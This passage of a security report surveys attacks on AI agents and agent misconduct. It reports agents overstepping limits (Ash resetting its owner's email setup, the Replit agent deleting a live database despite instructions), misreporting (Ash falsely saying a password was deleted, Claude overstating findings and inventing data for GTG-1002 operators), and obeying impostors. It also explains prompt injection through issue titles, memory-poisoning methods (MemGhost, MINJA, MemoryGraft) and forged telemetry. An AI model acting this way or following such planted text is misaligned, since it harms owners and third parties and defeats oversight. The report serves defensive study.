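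None of the three main accounts, by Khan, Rizwan and Bargury, includes a log of the agent following the instructions in the issue of 28 January. Khan calls the sorting job the most obvious entry point but says the attacker's route is unclear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* (2026) likewise says only that an unknown actor "reportedly" exploited it.

It is also uncertain whether one person carried out the whole attack. Bargury is highly confident that the same account was behind both the issue and the February release. But his working notes, in mbgsec's *Claude Code transcript* (2026), leave open the possibility that a third party obtained the stolen tokens and published the release. The notes' more cautious view is safer, since anyone who has a token can use it.

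Any one of several changes would have prevented the release, but each would have left a different problem. Deleting the right token on 9 February would have stopped the release of 17 February, but if the token was stolen in late January, the thief would still have had almost two weeks to use it. Keeping cached files out of the release job would have closed the suspected route to the publishing credentials, but an attacker could still have run code in the sorting job, where Khan found that the key for Cline's Anthropic account was exposed.

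Removing the shell and file-editing tools would have stopped the attack at the earliest point possible without relying on the model's judgement. Khan recommended limiting the agent to reading files and making the few GitHub calls needed to sort issues. A hostile title could still have led to a wrong label or a misleading reply, but the agent could not have installed anything. A better model might also have refused to follow the title, but Cline would have had to rely on it to refuse every later variation too.

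### hackerbot-claw: an agent reported as the attacker

In Cline's case, the agent belonged to the victim, but days after the unauthorised release, a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 began attacking other projects' build systems. Sharma (2026), in *hackerbot-claw*, named after the account, identifies seven targets between 21 February and 2 March, including Microsoft and DataDog projects.

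Published counts of the successful attacks vary. Sharma's article gives the number as at least four in one place, five in another and at least six in a third, while InfoQ (2026) reports five of seven. Sharma's case-by-case evidence explains most of the difference. The attacker's code certainly ran at three projects and probably ran at two more. At a sixth, part of the attack ran and then failed because of an encoding error. At the seventh, ambient-code, the attack failed.

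There is good evidence that the attacker used automation. The account's documentation described a catalogue of weaknesses that it used to scan projects, and BoostSecurity's *MegaGame10418* (2026) reports that the attacker used OpenClaw to find targets. The evidence that the program chose its actions without human direction is weaker, because it comes largely from the account's description of itself. The attacker made six attempts on one target in 18 hours, and the first four failed. Either a program acting alone or a person using one could have made the corrections that followed.

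Most of the attacks exploited classic vulnerabilities and did not depend on persuading a model. The targeted projects had jobs that ran code from strangers with the project's own permissions, or that treated a file or branch name as part of a command. The attacker would have exploited the same flaws whether it was a person or a program.

The ambient-code project, by contrast, used a Claude agent to review proposed code changes. The attacker replaced the agent's instruction file with one telling it to alter the project and post a false approval. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused both times and warned the maintainers. Sharma notes that its tools would not have let it change any files even if it had obeyed. But they did let it post comments, so only the model's refusal prevented the false approval.

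This result does not prove that Sonnet 4.6 would have resisted the attack on Cline. The wording differed, and an order to vandalise a project is easier to recognise as hostile than a request to install a helper program.

### Trivy, LiteLLM and the disputed connection

The most serious damage in the campaign was to Trivy, a free scanner for known software vulnerabilities. Its developer, Aqua Security, gives a chronology in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a misconfigured build job and stole a privileged token. Aqua Security disclosed the theft on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but some of the old ones still worked. On 19 March, an attacker used compromised credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy. The attacker also redirected existing version labels to altered code, so automated systems that used those labels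 ran it without any visible change. The code collected passwords and keys from the systems that ran it.

In its advisory (GCVE's *GHSA-69fq-xp46-6x23*, 2026), the Trivy project calls the March attack a continuation of the February one. It says the team did not revoke all the credentials at once, so an attacker with a valid token could have stolen the replacements. In *20 Days Later* (2026), an early report marked as preliminary, BoostSecurity instead suspected that the team had never replaced the original token. The advisory is better evidence on this point because it comes from the people who replaced the credentials.

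Sources also disagree about who stole the token. StepSecurity (2026) attributes the theft to hackerbot-claw on 28 February. BoostSecurity's investigation points to a different account, MegaGame10418, which was used to attack Trivy on 27 February. BoostSecurity dates the start of the bot's campaign to about five hours after that attack. A Trivy maintainer who examined the audit logs thought the same attacker was probably behind both accounts. If so, the autonomous bot may have used a token its operator had already stolen by other means.

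The March malware contains a label attributing it to TeamPCP, a known criminal group. Aqua Security considers this plausible because the code resembles the group's earlier tools, but warns that the label could be false. The advisory therefore supports a link between the two attacks on Trivy but does not establish that hackerbot-claw belonged to TeamPCP.

LiteLLM, a library for calling models from different suppliers, was hit by another supply-chain attack in March. GitLab's (2026) record of the Trivy compromise cites LiteLLM's security notice, and BoostSecurity's *AquaSecurity's Trivy Supply Chain Compromise Incident Response Guide* (2026) cites a report associating the LiteLLM attack with TeamPCP. These references connect the incidents, but they do not establish how the attacker reached LiteLLM or that an autonomous program was responsible. The evidence for an autonomous attacker concerns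 hackerbot-claw's campaign in February. Extending it to LiteLLM would require linking the bot to TeamPCP, and TeamPCP to an agent acting on its own.

### When public text reaches the build system

Before projects used agents in this way, an outsider usually had to submit code, take over a maintainer's account or exploit a badly configured job to reach a build system, so projects concentrated their checks on code. Bug reports needed little protection because a person would read them and decide what to do. When an agent with shell access reads them, filing a report can be enough to run a program. Rizwan calls Cline's arrangement "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

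Application security teams therefore have to treat issue titles, comments and project instruction files as possible commands whenever an agent reads them. Filtering the text stops only the attacks that the filter recognises. A stronger safeguard is to decide what a stranger should be allowed to make the agent do, and to give the agent only tools that can do no more than that.

That assessment has to include indirect access. Cline's settings stopped the sorting job from changing the repository, but the job could still affect the release job through the shared cache. BoostSecurity's guide recommends splitting automated work into separate jobs, each with only the secrets it needs. The Cline compromise shows that a job with publishing credentials also must not run files that a less trusted job can alter.

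Cline now publishes to npm with short-lived credentials that GitHub issues for each release. Had Cline done this earlier, a token stolen in January would have been useless by 17 February. Short-lived credentials would give less protection against an attacker whose code is already running in the release job, because that code could act while the credential is valid.

Each package also now carries a signed record of the source code and the job that produced it, which helps to expose releases made outside that job. StepSecurity flagged version 2.3.0 within 14 minutes, partly because it lacked such a record, which Likhith says earlier releases had. If tampered files had instead entered Cline's own release job, the malicious package could still have carried a genuine record.

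Users can reduce their exposure by waiting before they install new versions. Likhith recommends waiting two days, which would have been long enough to avoid Cline's compromised release, since it was available for only eight hours. A delay might not have helped Trivy's users, because the attacker also changed which code the existing version labels pointed to. Aqua Security advises them to identify the exact code by its cryptographic fingerprint instead of its version label, so that later changes to the label don't affect them.

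Limiting the agent also makes it less useful to the maintainers. A sorting agent with a shell can try to reproduce a reported bug, while one that only reads can do little more than label the report and suggest an answer. Cline removed its sorting agent and intends to limit any replacement to read-only work without a shell.

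## Poisoned memory: false records that steer later decisions

Cline ended its incident by removing the sorting agent, revoking the exposed credentials and publishing a clean release. Those steps would not be enough for an agent with long-term memory, which is a store of records the agent keeps between sessions. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants a false record in that store, and the agent can use it long after the attacker has left.

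### How an agent stores and selects memories

Some assistants keep their memory in ordinary text files. OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed, has one file for standing instructions and another for what it has learned about its user. It loads its core files into the context at the start of every session and edits them itself. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that such an agent decides what to record, revise or remove based on whatever is in its context, which may include a stranger's email.

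Other agents keep a searchable store of past tasks. Each record usually pairs a request with the steps the agent took to answer it, and the surrounding software saves the record when the task ends. Some systems save only the tasks that succeeded. To find records similar to a new request, the software compares lists of numbers that represent their meaning, as many office search systems do. A common measure is cosine similarity:

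similarity(q, r) = (q · r) ÷ (|q| × |r|)

Here q is the list for the new request and r is the list for a record. As the directions of the two lists get closer, the result approaches 1. The software then copies the highest-scoring records, often three to five, into the context.

The score measures resemblance, so a false record can score as well as a true one. The model receives a few solved tasks followed by an unsolved one in the same format, and it tends to continue the pattern. Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, call this tendency to copy retrieved successes the "semantic imitation heuristic". Nothing in a typical record shows whether its steps came from a real success or from an outsider's file. Developers cannot simply restrict memory to avoid the problem, because *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) reports that writing and retrieving records freely improves an agent's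 work on long tasks but also gives attackers more opportunity.

### Gemini and the 102-year-old user

Google's Gemini assistant can save facts about a user, such as an age or a workplace, which the user can read on a settings page. The security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a document could add false facts to this memory, and he describes the test in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Prompt Injection to Corrupt Google Gemini's Memory* (2025) dates the demonstration to February 2025.

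Rehberger uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked Gemini for a summary. Gemini generally did not use its memory tool while processing untrusted content, but the document instructed it to save false details about the user after his next reply. Gemini then treated his ordinary "yes" as a request to save them, and recorded that he was 102 years old and believed the earth was flat. When Rehberger asked how old he was, Gemini answered from the false record.

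Google rated the risk as low in both likelihood and impact. The likelihood rating is reasonable, since the victim had to open a hostile document and keep talking to Gemini, which displayed a notice with a link to the saved facts whenever it changed them. The impact depends on which fact is false. A wrong allergy could do much more damage than a wrong age, and Rehberger argued that the effect on an individual could be significant. He had planted false memories in ChatGPT the previous September, and Techzine reports that Google and other developers then restricted changes to long-term memory. The Gemini restriction failed because it relied on the model to identify whose request it was carrying out.

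### MemGhost: one email and no notice

In July 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published an attack designed to plant a false memory in an agent without a visible notice to the user. Their program, MemGhost, takes a false memory and writes an email intended to plant it. The attack succeeds only if the agent saves the record, doesn't mention it in its reply, and behaves differently because of it in a later session. The researchers trained MemGhost against a stand-in for a typical personal agent, so it needs no contact with the victim's agent before it sends the email.

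In each test of MemGhost, the researchers put one hostile email among harmless ones on a working mail server and had an agent process the inbox. They then opened a new session and asked an ordinary question. In one case, according to The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026), the false record was that the user's daily limit for transfers through the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000. Across 56 cases held out of MemGhost's training, the whole attack succeeded 87.5% of the time against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4, and 71.4% of the time against an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit running Sonnet 4.6.

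These rates come from background runs, in which the agent checks email on a schedule and often sends the user no message. Success was generally lower when the user could see a reply. The choice of cases also favoured the attack, because Zhang and colleagues wrote 200 and kept the 108 in which the false record, when inserted directly into memory, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. The 87.5% therefore mainly measures how often an email could plant and hide a record already known to work on that agent. The tests also began with the email already in the inbox, past any spam filter.

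### Two experiments on remembered tasks

Rehberger and Zhang's team attacked a person's own assistant from outside. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user of an agent whose memory many people share. A hospital agent, for example, might look up patient records for all staff and save every request in one store. The attacker asks normal questions about patient A and adds a claim that A's data has moved to patient B's file. If the agent accepts the claim, it repeats it in its reasoning, which the software saves. The attacker shortens the added claim over several requests until the saved question looks routine. When a doctor later asks about patient A, the agent retrieves the saved exchanges and looks up patient B instead.

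Dong and colleagues tested agents for medical records, online shopping and multiple-choice questions, running on GPT-4 or GPT-4o. For each pair of swapped patients, drugs, products or terms, they mixed 10 or 15 attack requests with 30 or 50 harmless ones, then asked 10 or 30 new questions about the item being replaced. On average, 98.2% of the attack requests produced a poisoned record, and the agent followed the attacker's reasoning on 76.8% of the later questions. That share ranged from 57% for swapped patients to almost 99% for swapped products. In the medical and shopping tests, performance on unrelated questions hardly changed, so staff using the agent for other work would have had little reason to suspect an attack.

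MemoryGraft plants false records of past successes in an agent's memory. Srivastava and He tested it on DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent from the open-source MetaGPT project, running on GPT-4o. The agent read a hostile documentation file and ran the code in it, which created a memory store of 110 records. Of these, 100 described sound practice and 10 described shortcuts, such as skipping data checks and marking the job as passed. The shortcut records carried labels like "validated" and "safe".

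The researchers then made 12 ordinary requests. For each one, the agent searched its store both by meaning and by shared words, taking up to three records from each search. It retrieved 48 records in total, of which 23 (47.9%) were poisoned. Random selection would have produced about 9% (10 ÷ 110), so the wording of the false records made them roughly five times as likely to appear as they would have been by chance.

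That figure covers only what entered the context, and Srivastava and He give no rate for how often the agent then took a shortcut. The 100 sound records also came from the attacker's file, so the experiment does not test how often an agent would retrieve the false ones from a memory that also held its own history. An agent that runs code from any document it reads also has a more immediate security problem than poisoned memory.

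### When memory already holds legitimate records

MINJA's main tests started with an empty memory or four records, but an agent in daily use would have many more. Dong and colleagues partly addressed this by varying the number of harmless requests. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the patient swap with correct records already in memory.

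| Test | Legitimate requests or records | Records retrieved per question | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, patients | 25 / 100 requests | 4 | 68.9% / 31.1% |
| Dong and colleagues, drugs | 25 / 100 requests | 4 | 95.6% / 88.9% |
| Dong and colleagues, products | 25 / 100 requests | 3 | 98.9% / 97.8% |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 0 / 6 records | 3 | 62% / 6.7% |
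| Sunil and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 6 records | 3 | 52.9% / 0% |
| Sunil and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini | 6 records | 10 | 38% |
| Sunil and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | 6 records | 10 | 27.3% |

Six records did more to stop the attack than 100 requests, but their content differed. Two of the six were correct answers about the patient under attack, and they took places among the retrieved records that poisoned ones would otherwise have filled. The harmless requests in Dong's main tests were unrelated to the victim. The retrieval method probably mattered too. Sunil's agent ranked records by how few single-character edits separated their text from the query, which favours records that name only the right patient. When the agent retrieved ten records instead of three, it retrieved poisoned ones again.

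Sunil and colleagues expect the attack to be much harder in a hospital with millions of records. That is plausible for patients with long histories, but less plausible for a new patient the agent has no correct records about. Their evidence is limited, since they tested one pair of patients and used two to four attack requests, while Dong's team used 15.

Crowding also offers no protection when the false record is in a file that the agent loads every session, which is the kind of file MemGhost targets. In a broader benchmark, *MemPoison* (2026), poisoned memory changed the answers of ten undefended agents in 55% to 67% of cases. Records that arrived through tool results or other agents did more damage than those from users, so tests like MINJA may understate the risk from outside content.

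### One record, three sessions

Suppose a manufacturer's office agent has a searchable memory. An employee asks it to summarise a web page about shipping delays. Hidden text on the page claims that the company's courier now takes bookings on a different website. The agent writes an accurate summary and saves the new web address to its memory without recording where it came from.

On 20 March, a second employee asks for an updated supplier list. The agent retrieves the note and copies the false address into the list. Nobody books a delivery that day, so the error has done no harm yet, but the address is now also in a document that colleagues will assume somebody checked.

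On 14 May, a third employee asks the agent to arrange an urgent delivery. The agent finds the note and the list, which agree, and sends a customer's details and a payment to the attacker's website.

IT Pro's *Trust your AI agents?* describes a shorter version of this that the security company Forcepoint demonstrated. A travel assistant saved a fake booking provider to memory from hidden text on a web page, then recommended it when a user later asked for travel advice.

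### Investigation and recovery

An investigator who opens the manufacturer's log for 14 May will find a genuine request, two matching internal sources, and a payment the agent was allowed to make. The agent read the hostile text 72 days earlier, in a session that produced a correct answer. Since then, the web page may have changed and the company may have deleted its March logs. To trace the address, the investigator needs a record of every change to memory, including the session in which it happened and the text the agent was reading at the time.

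Checking the agent one step at a time may not reveal the problem earlier. The Homeland Security Newswire article *AI Agents Can Now Remember and Hackers Can “Poison” Their Memories* describes a study of 2,614 simulated attacks, in which gradual changes and records activated by a later trigger could escape such checks until their effects appeared in later interactions. The studies reviewed in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) also tested long delays less than memory attacks in general.

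Restarting the agent clears its current context, then reloads the same memory. Updating the software or switching to a better model also leaves the stored data in place. Even a fix that keeps hidden text out of future memories does not remove the note from 3 March, which stays active until somebody deletes it or replaces the store.

Deleting the note isn't enough, because the agent can learn the false address again from the supplier list. If the software saves every completed task, as it did for Dong's medical agent, each answer based on a false record can also become a new one. The company therefore has to stop the agent from writing to memory, keep a copy as evidence, and search for everything derived from the original note. Restoring a backup from before 3 March would be quicker, but the company would first have to know the date, and it would lose more than ten weeks of legitimate memories.

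### Screening, origin, expiry and separation

Screening is meant to catch false records before the agent saves them. Sunil and colleagues had a model help score each candidate record for trustworthiness. With GPT-4o-mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, which left the agent with no memory. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 and gave each a perfect score, though 54 of them were poisoned. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o look for attack requests. A prompt written for the medical agent caught 131 of 135 attacks on patient records but none of the 135 on the shopping agent. A general prompt caught 53 of the shopping attacks, but it also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests about patients. In *MemPoison*, attacks still succeeded about 27% of the time after the memory was cleaned. Rehberger suggests asking the user before saving anything, which avoids relying on a model's judgement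 but interrupts the user every time.

Recording where each memory came from would help both the agent and the investigator. Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign each record after a task succeeds and ignore any record without a valid signature. They have not tested this, but it should block their attack, in which outside code writes the records. In MINJA and MemGhost, however, the agent writes the false record and might well sign it. Each record therefore needs a label that names the source of the content as well as the writer, and the label has to stay attached when the agent summarises or copies the record. What the agent may do with a record also has to depend on its source. For example, a courier's address from an unknown web page could be good enough for a list of leads, but not for a payment.

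Expiry limits how long a forgotten record can do harm. If the manufacturer's agent had dropped unconfirmed notes after 30 days, it would have deleted the 3 March note before the May booking, though the copy in the supplier list would have remained. Expiry also removes useful facts that rarely change. Dong and colleagues point out that an attacker can plant a record just before the victim asks a question, too late for expiry to remove it.

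Giving each user a separate memory blocks MINJA's usual route, because the attacker's requests no longer enter the store that the victim's agent searches. The attacker would have to take over the victim's account instead, which is harder. Developers share memory so that staff can benefit from one another's solved tasks, and separating it removes that benefit. Separation also does not protect against MemGhost or the Gemini attack, where the false record enters through something the victim's own assistant reads.

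## Agents misled by false claims and false evidence

An attacker can sometimes misdirect an agent just by lying about who is asking, what that person is allowed to do, or what has happened. The attacker does not have to hide a command in an email, as in EchoLeak, or plant a record in the agent's memory. The agent takes an action that would be reasonable if the lie were true. For example, an assistant that shuts down a server when its owner asks is working properly, but the same shutdown is a security failure if the request came from a stranger using the owner's name.

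False claims are hard to filter. A classifier can look for instructions in a document, but "I am the owner" is an ordinary sentence, and its wording doesn't show whether it is true.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week study in which twenty AI researchers tried to break six working agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, and each had its own virtual machine, long-term memory and a shell. They talked with people mostly on Discord, a group-chat service, and also handled email. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

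Each agent had an owner, who had configured it and could change its permissions. Everyone else was a non-owner. No separate mechanism reliably enforced the difference, so the agents had to distinguish owners from non-owners using their instructions and the conversation.

The agents were less independent than this access suggests, because people started most of their actions and scheduled tasks often failed to run. Shapira and colleagues report eleven main cases, one of which happened after the two weeks. Ten describe failures, and one describes two agents solving a technical problem together. Five further cases cover attempted attacks that mostly failed.

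### Obedience to people who were not the owner

The two Claude agents, Doug and Mira, listed files, transferred data and ran shell commands for people who had no connection with their owner. They generally complied unless a request looked openly harmful. One of the Kimi agents, Ash, gave a non-owner a list of 124 emails after he claimed he was short of time. It then gave him the text of nine messages unrelated to him.

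Whether an agent disclosed information could depend more on how a request was worded than on what it would reveal. An agent called Jarvis refused to give a non-owner the social security number in an email, but when asked for the whole email, it supplied the number along with bank and medical details.

In another test, a non-owner changed his Discord display name to that of Ash's owner. Ash noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused his requests. He then opened a private chat, where the earlier conversation was not in Ash's context, and Ash accepted him as the owner. Ash then deleted the files that held its memory and instructions at his request, and he changed its name and reassigned administrative access.

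Ash's real owner could properly have asked for all of this, so Ash's mistake was about who was asking. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, which would help on Discord but not on services without a reliable ID. This fix would also still depend on the model comparing the owner's ID with the sender's. Ordinary code that checks the sender's ID before any privileged action would be safer, because nothing the model is told could change the result.

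The eleventh case shows how one false premise can support another. A researcher posing as Ash's owner reported an invented emergency involving a dangerous man and told Ash to warn as many people as possible. Ash emailed the accusation to its whole contact list, and within minutes several recipients were asking about it. Even a genuine owner could have been mistaken about the man, but Ash did not look for evidence before spreading the claim.

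### A disproportionate action and a false report

In the study's first case, a non-owner asked Ash to keep a secret, a made-up password she had sent by email. She later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting a message, and she rejected its other suggestions. It eventually offered to reset its entire email setup, which it called a "nuclear" option, and asked her to confirm. She did, and Ash reset it.

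Ash reported that the password was gone, but it had removed only its local email setup. The owner found the message with the password still in the mailbox on the email provider's website. The owner also lost Ash's email connection and had to reinstall it by hand.

A false premise explains only part of this failure. Even if the password had been real, destroying the owner's email setup would have been a poor way to protect it, since the non-owner could have changed the password. Ash did ask for confirmation before taking a drastic step, but it asked the non-owner, who wanted the step taken, instead of the owner, who would lose the email setup.

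Anyone who believed the agent's false report of the deletion would have had no reason to change the password, and another agent could have stored the deletion as a fact. Asking the agent to repeat its account would not have exposed the error, but the owner found it by checking the mailbox. Shapira and colleagues found other cases in which agents' reports did not match the results.

They attribute many of the failures to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a representation of whom the agent serves, who else its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, they argue, an agent tends to satisfy whoever speaks most urgently, most recently or most forcefully. This explanation fits the cases well, but they did not test it by giving some agents clearer rules about stakeholders and comparing the results.

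### What the cases cannot show about frequency

The agents also resisted some determined attempts to manipulate them. Jarvis refused a non-owner's request to alter stored emails, although it had already disclosed their contents to the same non-owner. Doug and Mira rejected an email from a researcher who claimed to be their real owner and said that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts.

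The two agents' reasoning in the second case was weaker than the result suggests. To test the claim, they asked the owner's Discord account whether it was genuine, but an impostor in control of that account would also have said yes. They then treated their agreement with each other as extra confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

Shapira and colleagues did not set out to estimate failure rates. A single case can prove that a failure is possible, but estimating its rate requires knowing the number of attempts, and they did not record every unsuccessful attempt. Several researchers tried and failed to impersonate the owner before one of them succeeded.

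The cases also can't be used to rank the two models. Ash, which ran on Kimi, appears in many of the worst incidents, but the researchers did not give every agent the same requests the same number of times. They were trying to provoke failures, and the agents ran on early software with unusually broad permissions. A company could see far fewer failures if its agent deals mostly with honest colleagues, or face many more attempts if it exposes a similar agent to the public.

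### False system records

Controlled trials can measure how often agents are misled, which case studies don't show. In *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues (2025) tested agents that manage IT operations. When a service develops a fault, such an agent reads the system's telemetry (its error logs, performance figures and request histories), works out a cause and proposes a repair, which a person or another program can carry out.

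The attacker in these tests could reach the system only through its public interface. The attacker caused errors there to insert false explanations of the fault, along with a harmful repair, into the telemetry. The agent's goal was still to fix the service, but it now had false evidence about how to do so.

The researchers used three simulated services: a social network, a shop and a hotel-booking site. They tested two agent designs, each running on GPT-4o and on GPT-4.1. The attacker wanted the agent to make one of three repairs: installing software from a hostile source, returning to a version with a known security hole, or weakening a security setting. The researchers ran each of the 36 combinations (3 × 2 × 2 × 3) five times, for a total of 180 trials.

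The attack success rate averaged 90%, with 96% for GPT-4o and 84% for GPT-4.1. It was highest on the social network (97%) and lowest on the hotel site (82%), where the false explanation could reach the agent only as part of a web address, which garbled the text. A separate breakdown of the failures lists 20 unsuccessful runs, which would put the overall rate at 89%, a negligible difference.

A trial counted as a success when the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's. The rate measures bad decisions rather than completed break-ins, because a reviewing engineer might have rejected the proposal. Another language model judged whether the repairs matched. The researchers checked 20 of its verdicts by hand and found no mistakes.

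Pasquini and colleagues also tried ten standard injected commands, three times each, on what they considered the easiest combination to attack. None succeeded. The agent identified the text as malicious in 53.6% of these runs and ignored it in most of the others. The same agent could thus recognise a command from an untrusted source as malicious but still accept a diagnosis from one.

Evidence and command are hard to separate here, because each false diagnosis came with a recommended repair. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), which covers agents that investigate intrusions, classes text that an attacker gets into a log as structurally identical to indirect prompt injection. That fairly describes how the text reaches the agent, but its content still matters in practice, because three detectors built to catch injected commands consistently missed the false diagnoses.

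*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a coding agent that chooses software libraries by how often they have worked in the past. An attacker falsifies those records so that a secure library appears to fail and a hostile one appears to succeed. The agent then recommends the hostile library because it has the better record. The attacker plants no recommendation or other suspicious text, so a defender has to look for oddities in the data, such as a single source reporting most of the failures.

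### Why a false diagnosis can look convincing

The agents sometimes made the attacker's story more believable. In one run, the false diagnosis was an outdated web server. The agent looked up the exact version in use and added it to its explanation, so its report combined an accurate detail from inside the system with a false cause. An engineer who checked the version number would have found it correct and might have trusted the rest.

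*Agentic Cloud Decoys* raises the same concern about security investigations. If most of an agent's findings rest on good evidence, an analyst may also accept one that rests on evidence an attacker supplied.

Pasquini and colleagues built AIOpsShield, a defence that does not require the agent to spot the lie. Before the agent reads a record, ordinary software substitutes a neutral label for any text an outsider could have written. An error message about an unknown user would then contain "User 12" instead of the name the outsider typed. When the researchers repeated their attacks with this protection, none succeeded, and they report that the agents' normal work did not suffer.

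The defence works because an agent rarely needs an outsider's exact words to diagnose a fault. It can fail if the software does not recognise a record's format, and it does not cover other sources of information. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of such agents, points out that support tickets, written repair procedures and staff chat may be out of date, incomplete or malicious. Replacing their text with labels would remove the information the agent needs.

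The 90% rate applies to two models that are now old, and the experiment does not show how current models would perform. The newer of the two, GPT-4.1, was harder to fool, but it still proposed the attacker's repair in 82.2% of trials in the more careful of the two agent designs, which supervises the agent's steps and lets it learn from past failures.

### GTG-1002: attackers who posed as security testers

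In the first two studies, researchers deceived agents to study them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real operation by a group that the company calls GTG-1002 and believes to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

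The operators told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences, and split the work into tasks that each looked routine. The story was plausible because companies hire people to break into their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a spy may run the same scan and try the same stolen password, but the tester has the target's permission. Claude could not establish from the task whether the operators had it.

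Some of Claude's later tasks should have raised more doubt. Sorting stolen data by its intelligence value, for example, is hard to explain as a test of a client's defences. Anthropic says Claude handled individual tasks without seeing their wider purpose. If so, the false identity was only part of the deception, and dividing the work kept Claude from seeing evidence against that identity.

Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack, using stolen credentials and deciding which data to take.

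Anthropic reports that Claude also misled its operators by frequently overstating its findings and occasionally inventing data. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. The operators had to check its results, which slowed them down, and Anthropic regards this as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The report gives no count of these errors and does not link them to the false cover story, so the cover story may not have caused them.

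### Doubts about Anthropic's account

Several security specialists questioned the report. CyberScoop reports that Kevin Beaumont criticised its lack of transparency and argued that existing tools could already do what it described. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* also reports his complaint that Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other defenders could use to look for the same intruders. It quotes Daniel Card, who called the report a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, who doubted that the attackers could get more out of the models than everyone else.

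These objections are strongest against the estimate of 80% to 90%. Anthropic bases it on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at times reached several operations per second. No person could type that fast, but a conventional scanning program can work at that speed, and the group relied mainly on standard open-source tools. The pace therefore shows that the operation was automated, but not how many of the important decisions Claude made.

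The critics quoted do not dispute that the operators lied about who they were, but outsiders can't confirm it because Anthropic did not publish the conversations. Without them, outsiders also can't tell whether Claude ever questioned the story, or which did more to secure its help, the false identity or the division of the work.

### The comparison with social engineering

Social engineering means deceiving a person into revealing information, granting access or doing something harmful. Anthropic uses the term for what GTG-1002 did to Claude, and Shapira and colleagues describe the main weakness of their agents as social. Many of the methods, such as a false identity, an urgent deadline or a plausible reason for an unusual request, are familiar from fraud against office staff. In each case, an available check could have exposed the lie.

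| Case | False premise | What the agent did | Check that could have exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash in the private chat | The sender is the owner | Deleted its own memory and instructions | Compare the account's permanent ID |
| IT-operations agents | The suggested repair will fix the fault | Proposed the harmful repair in 90% of trials | Look at which requests caused the errors |
| GTG-1002 | The target has agreed to a security test | Helped to break into real organisations | Ask the target for confirmation |

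The comparison works best for Ash, which faced an impostor. But an employee who had just refused an impostor would probably be wary if the same request soon arrived by another route, whereas Ash's suspicion did not carry over from one conversation to the next. Staff training has no direct equivalent for this problem, because the agent had already applied the right check and then lost the reason to repeat it.

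The IT-operations experiment is closer to planting forged evidence for an investigator, since the attacker never spoke to the agent or gained its trust. The forgeries were crude. In one record, the username field contained advice on repairing the server. An experienced engineer would probably find that odd, although Pasquini and colleagues did not test any engineers.

GTG-1002 differs from ordinary social engineering in who suffered the harm. A fraudster usually deceives an employee to rob the employer. Here, the operators deceived an agent working for them, and the victims were organisations that had no contact with the agent and no chance to correct what it had been told. This resembles hiring a locksmith to open somebody else's house, except that a locksmith can ask the neighbours or refuse to start without proof of address.

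An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of an agent, as with Cline, and then tell the same lie to many other agents. Staff can warn one another about a suspicious caller, and agents can sometimes do the same. The agent Doug refused a researcher's request to move a file, learned that Mira had agreed to it, and warned Mira that it looked like manipulation. Mira then decided to refuse the researcher's requests of that kind. But Doug and Mira shared a chat channel, and agents in different companies would normally have no such contact.

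People usually guard against deception by confirming unusual requests through a separate channel, such as by calling a known telephone number. Developers can build a similar check of an owner's identity into code. Permission to test another organisation's security is harder to check because it usually exists as an agreement between two companies. Anthropic responded to GTG-1002 by banning the accounts and improving its detection of attack patterns, which is based on what users do with the agent instead of what they tell it. This detection doesn't depend on the model recognising a lie, but it works only once an attack is under way.

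## Damage without an attacker: a deleted database and invented packages

An agent can also do serious damage when nobody is trying to mislead it. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. Coding models also recommend software packages that don't exist. No attacker causes this error, but one can exploit it by registering the invented name and waiting for an agent to install whatever they put there.

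### The Replit deletion

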